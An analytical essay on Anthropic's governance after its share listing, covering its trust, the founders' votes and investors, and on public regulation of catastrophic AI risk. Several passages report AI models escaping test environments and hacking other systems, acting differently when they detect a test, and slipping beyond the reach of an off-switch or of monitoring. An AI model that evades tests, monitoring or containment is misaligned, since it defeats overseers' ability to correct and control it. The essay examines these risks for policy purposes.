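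Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect a vote or an election "regardless of how they vote".

This blocks the takeover that drives Hart and Zingales's model of amoral drift. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis cited Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer whatever they thought of him as an owner. A public benefit corporation's directors may consider more than the price. At Anthropic, a bidder still could not control the board after buying every share on the market.

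On paper, the Trust chooses four directors and the founders choose three. But one of the Trust's four seats is "designated", according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). When the trustees fill that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

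Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its seven founders, sits on that committee. Reuters explained in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* that Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent of management but exempts companies that a single holder controls, and that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board. The exemption allows an executive to help contest one of the Trust's choices.

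In a serious dispute, the trustees and the founders could each count on three seats, and the staff might decide the seventh. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to overrule their board, whereas Anthropic's rules give its employees a smaller version of that power. This might protect safety, since many of them presumably joined because of the company's reputation for caution. But they are also superstakeholders, whose shares give them a reason to press for profit.

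Some accounts probably overstate the Trust's other powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes an opaque body that can stop company decisions, and Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, writes that it can delay or stop the release of a model. But according to Popular AI, Anthropic expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy in its prospectus, so they have to work through the directors they choose and the advice they give.

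It is unclear whether Anthropic's board has the final word on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit rule giving it that power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee depends on management, but it has a written power to halt a release.

### Who can end the Trust

The supermajority failsafe matters more now that the founders hold most of the votes. Sources usually give the threshold as 85 per cent of shareholders' voting power. Longterm Wiki is a reference site that uses an AI model to check its facts, and its page *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* traces this figure to one of Anthropic's earlier charters, so the figure may not apply to the listed company. loops found no such failsafe in the September 2026 charter and concluded that it must be in the agreement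 that governs the Trust, which was not public at the time.

If the threshold is still 85 per cent and the founders' special share counts towards it, outside investors could never end the Trust on their own, because all the Class A shareholders together have 49.9 per cent of the votes, which is 35.1 points short. The founders have 50.1 per cent and could end it with another 34.9 points, or about 70 per cent of the Class A votes.

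If the special share does not count, the founders would still have close to enough votes to block an 85 per cent majority, which takes just over 15 per cent. Each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own nearly 1.7 billion. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5 per cent of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion. Amazon and Google own 28 per cent of the company without votes. Allowing for these and other non-voting shares, the founders would have roughly 14 or 15 per cent of the Class A votes.

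On either assumption, the founders are the main check on the trustees. Mowshowitz similarly concluded from the new prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

This weakens Fried and Reiter's reason for preferring Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's, which was that investors could dismiss bad guardians. In the listed company, investors would need the founders' help to do that, or would at least struggle to do it if the founders objected. It also means that Anthropic follows only half of Tallarita's first lesson. The company has constrained its investors very tightly, but its two most senior executives belong to the group with the most influence over whether the Trust that oversees them survives. A board majority chosen by the Trust could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but the founders could keep him on the board and might then seek to end the Trust.

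The balance should shift over time. The founders' special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in their joint company, but the Trust's share has no expiry date. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make it hard to replace the directors quickly. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that point. The Trust may therefore be a stronger check on the founders' successors than on the founders.

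### Tallarita and other judges of the Trust

Tallarita discussed the prospectus with Frazier on a *Lawfare* podcast on 10 November 2026. Frazier's notes to the episode, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), list the subjects they discussed, which were the company's legal form, its financially disinterested trustees, its classes of shares, and what would make a commitment to safety last "even when in stark tension with profit". The notes give the questions but not Tallarita's answers. They show that he was still asking in 2026 what he had asked about OpenAI in 2023, and that he now applied his research on unequal voting rights to it.

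Frazier called Anthropic's structure one of the most interesting experiments he had seen in corporate governance, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve as trustees. He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Verge in remarks quoted by Tangermann that the founders and the Trust together hold the real power, so people have to decide whether they trust both to weigh society's interests properly. Her view fits the prospectus better than Frazier's, since the trustees' character will matter little if the founders are determined to overrule them.

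Others doubt that the Trust can do much. A former Anthropic employee told The Verge that it had no "meaningful power". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, expected little from it after the listing because trustees do not make daily decisions. That reason is weak by itself. Shareholders of ordinary companies do not make daily decisions either, but they still get their way because directors want to keep their seats. A better reason for doubt is that the trustees left a seat empty for months, since directors will worry about the trustees only if they expect them to use their votes.

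### The largest stock offering on record

Tallarita expected a lab that bound itself strictly to raise much less money than its vaguer rivals. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The total came to nearly $120 billion, including the extra shares the underwriting banks had an option to buy. The shares sold for $83 each and closed at $88.91 on the second day of trading.

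These figures count against any general claim that investors avoid companies with a mission. They are a poor test of Tallarita's prediction, which concerned contracts that stop a lab from pursuing profit. Anthropic's structure limits investors' votes but leaves every Class A and Class N share with its full claim on the profits. OpenAI did limit profits, and SoftBank made new funding conditional on ending that limit. The two cases suggest that investors will give up control of a promising AI company much more readily than they will give up returns.

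Investors were used to giving up control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Ritter also found that, among technology companies listed since 1980, those with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. An investor who knew this record had little reason to demand a discount when a founder held a majority of the votes, but a trust that elects most of the board is much less familiar.

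The seven buyers in the private sale included Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip designer Broadcom. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Google and AMD, another chip designer, put in $12.5 billion that replaced financing they had already promised. All seven accepted shares without votes, but suppliers also have contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

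These suppliers are superstakeholders too, and Anthropic depends on them heavily. It has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of September 2026. Lipton thought the need for money would be "the real constraint" on any social impulses the founders and trustees have. A company with such bills can afford to postpone a model for a few weeks, but a long halt would be much harder to afford, no matter who elects its directors.

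It is difficult to tell from the price whether investors accepted the Trust as a real constraint or judged it weak, because there is no identical company without a Trust to compare. Some professionals took governance seriously. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an analysis for investors written before the filing, gave governance the widest range of possible scores on its scorecard and listed founder control and the Trust's status among the unknowns.

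But the prospectus gave buyers reasons to expect the Trust to cost them little. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He took the filing to mean that the company would not slow its most advanced development unless the rest of the industry did the same. Experts quoted by ABC News said the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

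The most likely explanation is that investors accepted the loss of control because they did not expect it to reduce their profits much. That would fit Tallarita's view that ambiguity helps a lab raise money. The evidence would be stronger if directors chosen by the Trust held back a very profitable model. The share price and the terms suppliers offered in their next round of financing would then partly show how much restraint investors had expected.

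## Government control of catastrophic AI risk

Board Agenda quotes Tallarita's closing warning that company structures "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks." His argument for this is separate from his five lessons and would apply even to a board that cared only about safety. Gatti outlines the argument in his Jotwell review.

### Residual control

Contracts always leave gaps, so somebody needs residual control, the right to decide about an asset in situations that no contract covers. Suppose engineers at a chemical plant discover a fault that could cause an explosion, and none of the company's contracts mentions it. The board can still close the plant because it has residual control. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's special rules are attempts to give residual control to people who are more likely to use it safely.

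Tallarita called for "extraordinary legal controls" like those on nuclear proliferation and biohazards, because AI could become uncontrollable. A chemical plant stays closed once its owner closes it, but if an AI system no longer obeys its makers, it doesn't matter which of them has the right to switch it off, and even a safety-minded board would be too late to "pull the plug". He thought good corporate governance could help during the transition.

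The premise is less speculative than it was in 2023. In November 2026, Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that AI companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (press release, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Escaping a test environment is the same kind of failure as a system nobody can switch off, though much less serious.

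Companies can also lose control gradually. Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) points out that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. The company also warns that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude, its AI model, writes most of its code. A board in that position might not know that it should use its off switch, even if the switch works.

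Still, Tallarita concluded more than his argument supports. A board's veto is useless once a system is out of control, but a board can act earlier, before staff start using a model or, as OpenAI's safety committee can, before customers get it. A government that waits until control is lost has much the same problem as the board, because it can't make the software obey either, though unlike a board it could order every data centre in the country to shut down.

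The case for government control therefore needs another reason, and competition is one. A board can restrain only its own company, and as Fried and Reiter noted, a rival can take up any dangerous project it drops. Anthropic's founders told investors that they had delayed their most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". A government can impose the same delay on every lab in its territory. Tallarita's point about capital, that strict labs fall behind vague ones, supports public control better than the off-switch argument does.

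### Strine's case for outside rules

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, made a fuller case for outside regulation in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025). He relied less on the danger of runaway machines than on the history of tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol. Corporate lawyers often describe shareholders as "residual claimants", who profit only after the company has met its obligations to everyone else. Strine calls this nonsense, because companies pay out profits for years and shareholders often recover their whole investment from firms that never fully compensate for the damage their products cause.

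Tallarita compares a market without firm rules to a badly refereed football match, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half to survive. A company can end up doing the same even if nobody there is unusually greedy.

Strine's main remedy, at least at first, is strict liability, under which a company would pay for harm its AI caused even if nobody could prove carelessness. Later, the law might accept a defence from companies with reliable evidence that their systems were both safe and safer than human judgement alone. Courts would also look past subsidiaries until they found a parent company with human directors and enough money to pay. If they found none, the individual investors would pay, which departs sharply from the usual rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested.

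Making companies pay for the harm they cause could help a lot with accidents involving driverless cars or unfair refusals of loans. It would help less with a catastrophe, because no company can pay for damage that exceeds everything it and its investors own. The controls Tallarita wanted would therefore have to take effect before the harm occurs.

Tallarita cites nuclear controls as a model, while Strine cites the attempt to limit which countries have nuclear weapons as proof that nobody can stop AI's advance. But controls can slow a technology's spread without ending it, and the delay may be worthwhile. Strine himself wants the United States, the European Union and other wealthy countries to act together, since dangerous software crosses borders and companies can move to places with looser rules. A government acting alone would struggle to restrain foreign rivals, just as a single company's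 board struggles to restrain domestic ones.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The American government's main step so far is a voluntary accord with AI companies. The White House launched it on 29 September 2026, and the vice president praised the policy of working with the companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

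The accord had no deadlines until the companies met officials on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

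The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such access is close to the danger Tallarita described. But the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work, and companies have promised to meet their deadlines but are not legally required to.

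The accord also hands much of the problem back to company boards, since each company hires its own auditor and its own directors review its compliance. Strine favours board committees that specialise in a company's main risks, but he warns that boards have come to value independence over knowledge of the industry. His example is Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in 2001. Enron insured itself against a fall in its share price through entities funded with its own shares. Its mostly respectable directors apparently did not know this, because none of them had asked for a clear explanation. An independent committee that meets once in January could easily make the same mistake.

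Three stronger proposals are before Congress, but none has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What the government could block | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Dangerous models, though without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
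| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Release of any advanced model that lacks prior approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous; growth in capabilities beyond set bounds | Government staff inside the companies |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the controls Tallarita had in mind. Government evaluators would test a model before the company's staff used it, which matters because a dangerous system could do harm before its release. The government could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Like Strine, the sponsors would hold developers liable for harm their models do to third parties. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders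 to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government would depend largely on spotting an emergency in time, without routine testing to help.

In July, the FRONTIER Act was a bipartisan bill whose sponsors wanted uniform national standards to replace differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not formally joined it.

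Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Trump opposed regulation as recently as mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), but his administration may be less hands-off than that implies. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, and Brad Smith of Microsoft has complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

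Companies are trying to shape future regulation, which Strine considers one of the main obstacles to regulating well. He argues that political spending lets companies weaken the rules meant to restrain them, and he wants American companies to need a supermajority of shareholders to approve such spending. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, found wide disagreement among the companies. Anthropic has called for an agency that can block dangerous releases and a treaty with China to slow AI self-improvement. Google prefers that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. OpenAI wants a stronger federal testing centre but does not say whether the centre should be able to halt a release. Meta rejects review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could make America lose its lead.

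A company's public positions may also differ from what it seeks in private. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act of the time and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. If that reading is right, amoral drift can affect a company's lobbying as well as its products.

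### Outside assessors

A newer arrangement, between company rules and state control, is for a lab to let outsiders work inside it and publish what they find. Gadinis argues for this at Anthropic. He divides self-regulation into writing rules, applying them to particular decisions and monitoring the results. He thinks Anthropic does well at the first two, partly because it understands its technology better than any regulator does, but is still vulnerable on monitoring. In scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew of the trouble long before outsiders did. He thinks the Trust's power to elect directors can protect Anthropic's mission, but that directors still need a reliable way to learn about failures.

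In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and less freedom to publish.

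OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The groups publish independently within agreed limits, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full report might help criminals or competitors, but it gives each company a say over how much the public learns about it.

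The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, because bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank. METR can publish a damning report but cannot stop a release. Funding is another problem. Anthropic pays Accenture to assess it and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

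Even so, assessors address a weakness that appeared at OpenAI in 2023, when directors depended on a chief executive they did not trust. They could also give a future regulator trained people and tested methods, the kind of transitional help Tallarita expected from companies. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called independent monitors one of the most promising ideas and wanted a law to require them at every company. Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors at random, which would stop a lab from choosing a lenient one.

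### When the government wants fewer limits

Tallarita's remedy depends on a government that wants AI companies to be more careful. But in its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a security threat.

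A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. According to The Next Web, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

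Tallarita's worry about residual control was that a lab would be unable to restrain its own system. The majority's reasoning concerns the opposite problem, since the Pentagon objected that this lab could still restrain its system.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic does not refute the case for public control. The Pentagon was a customer arguing about how it could use a product, and a government might want freedom for its own uses while strictly regulating systems that could escape. Public authorities also want different things. The California court sided with Anthropic, and two state attorneys general pressed OpenAI to accept safety terms.

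But all three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. A secretary with the power to block a dangerous model could decline to use that power, or could threaten to use it against a company that refused military work. Congress therefore has more reason to leave state laws in force, as the bills do. There is also more reason to keep mission guardians after the transition Tallarita described, because a regulator cannot be relied on to refuse a dangerous use that the government wants.
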